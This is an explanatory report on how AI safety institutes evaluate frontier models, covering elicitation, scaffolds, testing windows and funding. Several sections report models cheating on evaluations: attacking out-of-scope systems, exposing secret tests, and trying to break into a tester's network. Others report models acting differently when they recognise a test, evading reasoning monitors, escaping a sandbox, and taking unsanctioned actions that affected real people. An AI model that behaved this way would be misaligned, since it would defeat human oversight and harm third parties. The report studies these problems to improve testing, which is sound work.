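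Researchers also disagree about whether the scaffold changes the ranking of models. Starace cites a 2026 study of 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks in which rankings remained stable even though scores were hard to predict. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that the scaffold's effect on rankings depends on the benchmark. Its measure of agreement between scaffolds was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the lower figure was very uncertain, with an interval from almost zero to 0.58. Stable rankings would help someone choosing between products, but they are less useful to a tester deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold, which depends on the score itself.

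None of these scaffold experiments varied fine-tuning, so they give no estimate of what more training would add.

### Abilities hidden by training

The experiments above assume that the model is trying to do the task. UK AISI has warned that somebody might manipulate a future system to fail particular tests while it keeps the underlying ability. METR made the same point about developers, who could adjust a model to fail the exact tasks in an evaluation. Active elicitation makes this harder, because fine-tuning may bring the ability back.

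Researchers can check their methods for drawing out abilities on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password. They then try to recover the ability without the password. Suppose such a model solves 80% of a set of problems with the password and 20% without it. If fine-tuning raises the score without the password to 65%, the researchers have recovered 45 of the 60 missing percentage points. They could not calculate this in an ordinary evaluation, because they would not know that the model could score 80%.

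If a handful of training examples restores an ability, the model probably had it all along, but thousands of examples might have taught it something new. Testers who succeed with a password-locked model might still fail with a model whose abilities are hidden differently, such as one that does badly whenever it recognises a test.

In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) suggested testing with a password-locked model as an optional check on the evaluators' procedure. It reported no results from this check and had not yet carried out a full evaluation under the guidelines. It described its recommendations as informed guesses.

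### Practice tasks and test tasks

Testers keep practice tasks separate from scored tasks because some of the gains from tuning do not carry over to new tasks. Suppose a model starts at 40% on both a practice set and a test set. After two weeks of tuning on the practice set, it scores 70% on the practice tasks and 50% on the test tasks, so only 10 of the 30 points gained in practice carried over. Testers who used the practice set for scoring as well would have reported 70%, overstating the model's performance on new tasks by 20 points.

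The separation can fail by accident. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench comes with an official agent that gives the model solved examples, some of which overlap with the benchmark's test tasks, according to research cited in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*.

Under a strict rule against touching the test set, a bug there could make a capable model fail. METR's guidelines therefore sort failures into "spurious", "real" and "tradeoffs". A failure is spurious if the software cuts off the end of the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds, and testers should correct it even in the final test. A failure is real if the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical point. Testers may work on real failures in the practice set, but they must leave any in the final test uncorrected.

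A tradeoff is a habit that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the token budget runs out. METR lets testers either correct these failures in the final test or work on them beforehand and accept the ones that remain. They can stop working on the practice set when they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing. If the practice score is much higher than the test score, METR advises trying a less heavily tuned agent, because the tuning may have made the model worse at new tasks.

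The strict separation may be too cautious in one respect. Someone attacking a single company can tailor tools to its network without needing them to work elsewhere, so a test score from general-purpose tools may understate what that attacker could do. But tuning on the test tasks would not imitate this well, because testers know the answers in advance, unlike a real attacker.

### A margin for later improvements

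A developer could allow for better techniques that users find after release by acting before the measured score reaches the dangerous level. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated a warning threshold as met if it passed at least half of the tasks. A model could therefore trigger precautions while still failing most of its attempts.

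The margin could also be an adjustment to the score. METR's 2024 protocol sorts tasks into levels, with the tasks in each level taking people about four times as long as those in the level below. It adds up a model's success rates across the levels to get a total, L, and converts this to a length of time, 4^L/60 hours. One of METR's example models has a total of 3.34, or about 1.7 hours. Suppose elicitation experiments suggest that users will gain half a level within a year. Adding 0.5 to the total doubles the time to 3.4 hours, since 4^0.5 is 2. A developer that had decided to add safeguards at 3 hours would then have to add them now.

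METR proposed that the size of the adjustment should depend on the developer's plans. A developer that lets anyone download a model has to allow for all the fine-tuning that outsiders might do. One that keeps the model on its own servers can allow for less, unless someone steals it. The time until the next evaluation also matters, because a longer gap gives users more time to find improvements that nobody has tested.

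The main objection is that past gains may not predict later ones. Davidson and colleagues thought that some techniques, such as taking the most common of many answers, probably gave one-time gains, and they expected diminishing returns from combining techniques. A margin based on the large gains of 2023 might then be too big and lead developers to restrict models that aren't dangerous. But they noted that larger models often benefit more from these techniques than smaller ones, so a margin based on older models might be too small. Starace's results for Opus are at least consistent with larger models benefiting more.

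The experiments support having a margin but don't show how large it should be. METR's extra work raised GPT-4's score by 8 points, while the scaffold studies of 2026 found gains from zero to more than 20 points for a single model. Most of them used programming or general research tasks, so a margin for biology or hacking would be based on gains measured in other fields.

METR suggested setting cautious thresholds at first. If a model crossed one, the developer would pause and run better tests before deciding whether to take expensive precautions. This would make an overly large margin less harmful, though METR acknowledged that developers under pressure might design the new tests to get the result they want. It also recommended checking the estimate afterwards, by asking another team to try to beat the original score and by comparing the forecast with what the model could later do, so that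 errors in one margin could inform the next.

Davidson and colleagues add that a developer may need a smaller margin if it controls access to the model, watches how people use it and can block risky modifications.

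## Audits of the tests and revisions of the methods

A model's score can change even when the model doesn't. Testers may discover that their software marked right answers as wrong, or that the model used a shortcut to get its score. A test may also become so easy that every strong model passes, and testers may replace it with one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Some of these problems make a model look weaker than it is, while others make it look stronger.

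### One model at three institutes

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which all three belonged, set up this pilot to learn how institutes could test a model together.

One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. But Singapore measured 89.9%, while Britain measured 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's reply and how many tokens the model could use for its reasoning. Correcting these settings raised Singapore's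 score to 96.2%.

Singapore's first run counted 10.1% of the answers as wrong, and the corrected run counted 3.8%, so more than 60% of the apparent mistakes came from the set-up. This 6.3-point error was about twelve times the 0.5-point margin the American institute gave for its own score. Repeating the test would not have exposed the error, because the same settings would have produced it again. Singapore had two other scores to compare with its own, which an institute testing an unreleased model alone does not have.

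The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The F1 score gives partial credit when the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

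The four examples probably explain most of the gap between Britain and Singapore, since the two set-ups were otherwise similar. The American team changed the reasoning and the instructions and spent extra time improving the prompt, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. None of these scores is a mistake. The American score best shows what the model can do with some effort, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would get. The institutes found that a range of scores across set-ups described the model better than any single score.

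Only the American institute ran the pilot's third benchmark, which covers fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples in the prompts were in English for every language, which may account for some of the gap.

### Reading the transcripts

Agent tests are more prone to faults than mathematics problems because every attempt depends on a scaffold, several tools and a simulated computer. Reviewers read transcripts to determine which failures were the model's own. They look for refusals, faulty tool calls and signs that the model gave up, and they check whether successful attempts relied on shortcuts.

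In a 2025 case study, UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from its private hacking tasks. Nine models from two developers, "A" and "B", had made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks. Staff read a sample of failed attempts, then measured features such as transcript length and the number of tool calls. They also searched for telltale phrases and had another language model label some messages.

The most serious fault affected a model UK AISI called B4. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in these were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this refusal in the tool for submitting flags. The software treated it as a wrong guess and prompted the model to continue, so B4 called the tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute concluded that it could not comment on B4's ability to solve tasks the model had never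 tried.

The effect of refusals on a Pass@10 score depends on how they are spread across tasks. Suppose a model solves a task on 20% of the attempts it doesn't refuse. If it refuses three of its ten attempts, its chance of at least one success drops from 89% to 79%. If it refuses all ten, the chance is zero, and the task looks beyond the model's ability.

Other models began the work and then gave up, either declaring the task impossible, asking the user for help or no longer using their tools. One resignation message from model A1 began "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration". Models B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold was designed for a call in nearly every one. Whenever a message had no call, the scaffold added a prompt to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the record the model was working from.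 The reasoning models from developer A hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the testers had set it to "high".

These faults can hide ability, but a model may also give up because it has nothing useful left to try. UK AISI acknowledged that its data do not show which failures better prompts or a different agent would prevent. The two newest models it tested rarely gave up on the tasks it checked for this, but one had usage-policy warnings in 31% of its transcripts, so a newer model can still have faults of this kind.

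### Cheating

Transcripts also contain successes that the model achieved by cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules as a shortcut to the goal. The institute had a language model read the reasoning and actions in each hacking run and flag any attempt to cheat.

Every model tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor can miss cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, and UK AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more than its ability.

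Models searched the internet for published solutions, attacked machines that were not part of the exercise, or probed the test software for the answer. In one test, staff had accidentally made the task impossible to solve. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems, and the attempt set off a security alert. Without a review, the staff's mistake could have led testers to underestimate a model that failed honestly but might have solved a working version of the task, or to overestimate one that cheated successfully.

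These percentages count attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed, so a rate of 14% does not mean that 14% of a model's score is undeserved. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and it believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. That belief depends on how well reviewers can recognise cheating. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Checking by hand also takes time, which is scarce when a release date is close.

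Cheating had a much larger effect on the time horizon that METR (2026) tried to measure for GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the contents of a task's secret tests. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways from the same runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
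| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but this may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

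### Faulty and worn-out benchmarks

CAISI's tests of Chinese models included SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raised their scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowered them.

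Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in one model's score and still distort a comparison between models. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and a model can really solve 80 of them. If the grader wrongly rejects one correct solution in ten, the model scores 72. If the model has also memorised solutions to ten of the problems it can't solve, the grader accepts nine of those and the score rises to 81. That is close to the correct score of 80, but an equally able model that had never seen the problems would score 72.

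CAISI was still using SWE-bench Verified when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that April. An old benchmark remains convenient because many earlier models have a score on it, but it becomes less informative as scores approach the maximum. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) used SWE-bench to compare models in a basic scaffold with the best agents that outsiders had built. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the success rate by almost 40%. The gap later narrowed, and UK AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had come to matter less or the benchmark was running out of difficult problems.

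METR revised its time-horizon tasks in January 2026, partly because it had few long ones. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, gives noticeably narrower intervals around its estimates for recent models. It also gave different estimates for models that had not changed. METR attributes most of the differences to the new set of tasks and to chance, and only a small share to its new testing software. The number of long tasks is still small, and the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol became extremely wide once METR left out the ones on which the model had cheated.

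Models have also quickly solved UK AISI's hardest exercises. After Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026, the institute built harder simulated networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run. Kovacs (2026) covered the result for the trade publication SecurityWeek in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. Success rates on Zero Energy therefore can't show which model is better or how much harder a network either could break into.

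Evaluators disagree about which way benchmark scores usually err. UK AISI warns that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of a model's capabilities. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated benchmark results as rough upper bounds on real-world ability, because agents rarely do as well in real use. Both views can be right, because better tools might raise a model's score on the same tasks, and the model might still do worse on a real company's work, which isn't set up for automatic scoring.

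### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Testers can't learn how a model will behave in use if it behaves differently whenever it notices a test. Suppose a model takes a harmful shortcut in 20% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. If it recognises 96% of test runs as tests, the testers will see the shortcut in only 0.8% of runs (4% × 20%).

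There is some direct evidence that this can happen. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving Claude models a programming task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, peralice opened the prompt with an extra sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. That sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

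Most published figures show how often a model notices a test, which is easier to measure than how noticing affects its behaviour. Anthropic's investigators examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during behaviour tests. In 43% of transcripts, they judged that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't correct the test results for the change.

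OpenAI's newer models can also often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) recounts that OpenAI's system card, or safety report, for GPT-6.2 Astra found more signs of this than before. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

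Testers can try to make a test look more like real use, but small inconsistencies in the data or tools may reveal that it is a test. In April 2026 UK AISI reported on an agent it had placed in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite staff precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

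A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of the hacking exercise that led to UK AISI's August disclosure. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought it was in a simulation.

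Evaluation awareness weakens tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A model that breaks into a server has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is less certain evidence, because a model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance together in its chemical and biological section.

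Reviewers usually look for signs of awareness in a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the institute's findings from tests before release. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the team expected.

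凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes. It also reports that newer models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, and that in 96% of runs in one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. A model can consider that possibility without believing it, so this figure can't simply replace the 96% in the example above.

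UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. If models write down less of their reasoning, reviewers will find it harder to tell a model that can't do a task from one that chose not to.

### From question sets to simulated networks

UK AISI has changed its methods partly because models became too capable for the old tests and partly because those tests left out much of what matters in practice. In 2024 it often began by putting hundreds of questions to a model and scoring the answers automatically. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on biology and 48% on chemistry. Models overtook the biology experts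 in early 2024, and by 2025 the best were about 60% above the experts' score, which works out to roughly 61%. Scores were still far enough below 100% to compare models, but good answers did not show that a model could help someone carry out an experiment.

The institute therefore added longer tasks in which a model writes a complete laboratory protocol. Graders marked each protocol out of ten, and a mark below five meant that it lacked at least one essential component. Researchers tried some protocols in a laboratory to check the marking. In agent tasks, models had to find genetic sequences in online databases. An easy version supplied the database keys, while in a hard version the model had to work out which sequences it needed.

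Studies with people addressed the question of misuse more directly. Non-experts who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those who had only the internet (95% interval, 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, that would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI, or 2.7 times as high.

UK AISI also expanded its hacking tests, from the 47 tasks it used for o1 in 2024 to 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty by spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It raised token budgets in some tests and added simulated networks such as The Last Ones.

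### Comparing results across methods

Improving a test can make progress harder to measure, because old and new scores may describe different things. In 2024 o1's Pass@10 on apprentice-level hacking tasks was probably 36%. A year later, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that models completed apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time on average. The 14-point difference means little, because both the metric and the definition of apprentice level had changed. Pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so it can't be lower than the average success rate and is usually higher. In 2024 an apprentice had one to three years of experience, but the later report describes the level as less than one year.

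UK AISI's change to internet access also makes scores harder to compare. Open access was standard in its hacking tests until the 2026 incident, but it no longer is. If a new model scores lower than an old one, nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the new model is less capable or whether the old one benefited from being able to download tools and information or find a published solution online.

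The most direct remedy is to run old models on the new test. Suppose an old model scored 50% on the old test and scores 25% on its harder replacement. A new model that scores 45% on the replacement is clearly ahead, though it would look slightly weaker if its score were compared with the old model's 50%. UK AISI did this on Zero Energy by including GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved it. The contrast between the models shows a real advance, even though the exercise had no earlier scores.

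Re-running models takes money and staff time, and a developer may have withdrawn the old model. In the exercise that led to the 2026 incident, UK AISI was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs, or about nine runs per model on each network. When METR re-estimated old models for Time Horizon 1.1, it left out some that had been far from the frontier when they came out, because they were unlikely to change the trend.

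A cheaper method is to keep some "anchor" tasks in both the old and the new test. If an old model solved 12 of 30 anchor tasks and a new one solves 21, testers can compare those results directly, provided they kept the scaffold, tools and token budget the same. With only 30 tasks, the standard error of each score is about nine percentage points, so testers can detect large changes more reliably than small ones. Once every new model solves all the anchor tasks, or the solutions have leaked into training data, testers have to choose new ones while they can still link the two sets by running some models on both.

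Testers can also publish a version number for their method, as METR does, with a list of what changed. The pilot's three teams could trace their disagreement on GSM8K because they had recorded their settings and could share their code. The version should cover the scoring rules too. In UK AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, according to 凤凰网. But it refused in 64% of all runs, and counting those refusals as failures would lower the figure to about 16%.

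## The record of testing time, staff, money and access

Reading transcripts, repairing faulty tools, tuning a scaffold and running long attempts all take time, and the developer largely decides how much time outside testers get. The institutes also need skilled staff and money. The public record is incomplete, but it allows a rough comparison between what thorough testing requires and what testers have had.

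### How long thorough testing takes

In its 2024 pilot scheme, UK AISI gave a rough duration for each of three tiers of testing.

| Tier | When the institute uses it | Main work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | To spot possible concerns quickly | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | When the light tests suggest a relevant rise in ability | Tailored elicitation, new attack strategies, some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
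| Elevated | After a large jump in ability or worrying standard results | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes studies of human uplift | Several weeks |

Red-teaming here means specialists probe the model by hand, as an attacker might. UK AISI warned that the light tier has low accuracy and gives little confidence that its results are close to the best the model can do. It intended the standard tier for "meaningful conclusions".

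If the institute runs the tiers one after another and "several weeks" means three, the whole process takes five weeks at the fast end of each tier's range. At the slow end, with four weeks for the elevated tier, it takes eight. Staff could save time by starting the expert work before the automated results are in, but they would then use scarce expert hours on models that may not need them.

UK AISI called the tiers a work in progress and its "ideal end state", so these durations were its goals. METR's 2024 plan, which set aside about a month for a single evaluation of autonomy, also seems to describe a goal.

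### The time evaluators have had

METR had access to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for three weeks before their release in April 2025, and to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release that August. Three weeks is enough for automated tests and some tailored elicitation. METR used only simple scaffolds on o3 and expected that more elicitation could have raised the model's performance.

Other testers had less time. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, published by the Financial Times in April 2025, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days for some evaluations, after previously allowing several months. Some testers of o3 had less than a week, while testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

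OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation may well explain part of the cut in testing time, but it does much less to speed up expert probing or studies of people attempting a task. The remark about GPT-4 comes from one unnamed person, but it is a reason to doubt that a few days of automated tests would find everything.

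The American institute's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI promised access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That phrase sets no minimum number of days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* indicates that in 2026 CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's most advanced models only days before the government forced the company to take it offline.

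### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set the length of the window for the government's new classified track. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with the most powerful models before their public release. Technology companies reportedly pushed to cut this to 14 days, according to an AFP story in The Standard.

Trump had planned to sign the 90-day version on 21 May but dropped it that day. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had reportedly called to warn him that it would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Sacks also worried that a voluntary review could become mandatory. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had made similar calls, but Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, denied that either man had spoken to Trump before the decision. LaCasse, in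 *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, found the signed order almost identical to the draft, except that the window had shrunk to 30 days.

Under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers three days is still within the terms. In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale expected the length to be open to negotiation and told clients that the government gets no veto and that developers keep control of the release date.

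The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, though news reports often describe them as ending at the public release. If the partners get a model six weeks before the public does, the government could start testing it 72 days before the public release.

The order covers a narrower range of dangers than CAISI's agreements do. Only "advanced cyber capabilities" make a model a covered frontier model, so a model that gave excellent advice on growing a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. CAISI can still test such a model for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements.

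The table compares the three proposed windows with UK AISI's tiers, run one after another at the speeds given above.

| Window | Where it comes from | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Industry's reported request | The light tier, plus the standard tier if both go quickly |
| 30 days | The signed order | The light and standard tiers, with 2 to 16 days left over |
| 90 days | The shelved draft | All three tiers, with about 5 to 8 weeks left over |

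American agencies may work faster than this, since their classified tests cover only hacking. But even at the fast end, all three tiers take 35 days, which is longer than the order's window. The Congressional Research Service lists three ways the order could leave gaps: the review may be too short to identify potential risks, major developers may decline to take part, and the definition of a covered model may be too narrow.

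A developer that releases models often could also have several under review at once. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). If Google kept up that pace and the government reviewed every model for 30 days, it would be reviewing two or three from Google alone at any time (4 × 30/49, or about 2.4). With 90-day reviews, it would be reviewing about seven.

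The actual workload would be lighter, because some models would fall below the hacking threshold and some products share an underlying model. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different restrictions. Still, a small team that must start a new review every two weeks will struggle to give each one the several weeks that expert work needs.

### Arguments over the length of the window

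The first argument for a short review window is that a long one would delay models from domestic developers but not from foreign ones. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was on the market in June 2026, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, was out by early September. A 90-day review would have delayed Mythos 5 until about the time Mythos 5.1 actually came out.

Sacks argued in May that government approvals before release were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview at the time, but it released a public version with extra safeguards in June, about two months after it had announced the model. The developer alone decides how long to withhold a model, and it can release the model before a thorough review would be finished.

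Developers also have to trust the government with valuable secrets. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems could become a target for attackers if they collect sensitive details about models, and that participating companies may face probing questions about their training data and model design. A longer review prolongs some of that exposure, though tighter security would reduce it without shortening the tests.

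Because the scheme is voluntary, demanding longer reviews could reduce the total time the government gets for testing. If, for example, ten developers would accept a 30-day review but only three would accept 90 days, the longer review would produce 270 days of testing instead of 300, and the government would not test the other seven developers' models. Nobody has published evidence on how many developers would refuse a longer review.

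The main arguments for a longer testing period are that testers can examine the model in more depth and the developer has more time to act on their findings. If testers find a serious weakness on the last day, the developer has to release the model with the weakness or postpone the launch. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that a later review can still uncover problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. Anthropic has changed its defences because of UK AISI's findings on earlier models.

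Short access can also make outside testers less independent. A developer has months with its own model, while outsiders with only a few days may have to rely on the developer's prompts, tools and choice of tests. UK AISI values outside testers partly because they are free to choose which risks to examine without a conflict of interest. To use that freedom, they need time to build and debug their own tests.

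Testers could avoid part of this conflict by starting earlier, on a version still in training. In 2025, Anthropic gave government researchers systems at several stages of development. But the final version may be more capable than the one tested. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), American officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing later makes the results more relevant to the product but leaves less time to act on them.

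The evidence about elicitation and token budgets suggests that testers can discover many of a model's dangerous capabilities in 30 days, but can't confidently rule others out. The argument for 90 days is therefore strongest when a model's results are unexpected or borderline. UK AISI's tiers reserve the longest work for such cases, whereas the executive order sets the same maximum for every covered model.

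### Money and staff at the two institutes

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the other $5 million is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff and almost six times as much funding, which implies a budget of a little under $90 million.

Making 1,000 attempts at each of 40 tasks might cost $4 million, more than a quarter of CAISI's annual funding. If an autonomy evaluation of the kind METR planned cost $3 million, five of them would use up the year's funding.

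Members of Congress have proposed raising CAISI's funding. Representative Jay Obernolte has said that the center probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He and Representative Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would authorise that amount, but they had not introduced it when Transformer described it. A separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the center's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed the committee to include.

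The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations rather than new funding, and that it is unclear what resources agencies will have for technical work such as building the classified tests.

It is unclear whether the British institute's larger budget has produced more evaluations. In the US, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, while UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on tests of more than 30 models by December 2025. A count of evaluations can't be compared directly with a count of models, and an evaluation may involve anything from a few days of automated tests to several weeks of expert work.

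Some evidence suggests that UK AISI and CAISI get different results. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. But developers write these reports, and they may have left out CAISI findings that the US government wanted to keep private. CAISI may also have spent its time measuring the models' abilities, while UK AISI was trying to break their safeguards.

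CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of the center. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST took over temporarily. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

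The center still had no permanent leader on 8 November, when ABC News called it "tiny". The same Associated Press story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), reports that the White House had recently asked center officials to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about their independence. A tester who answers to the officials in charge of AI policy may find it harder to deliver an unwelcome result, though none of these reports shows that this has happened.

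### Agreements and lost access

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with three more developers widened its access. According to NIST, they allow tests in classified environments and studies of models after release, and evaluators from elsewhere in the government may take part. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil of Reuters report that details of the agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation.

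The agreements are voluntary, but the government can pressure developers in other ways. In June the Commerce Department gave a leading developer ninety minutes to comply with a directive, and the company suspended worldwide access to its most advanced models, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, identifies Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as the models the government took off the market that month. The government imposed export controls on them, then worked with Anthropic on their security before the company made them available again.

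CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect on that decision. Transformer describes the center as only peripherally involved, although someone had reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do. Better tests would not have changed much if the officials making the decision gave the results little weight.

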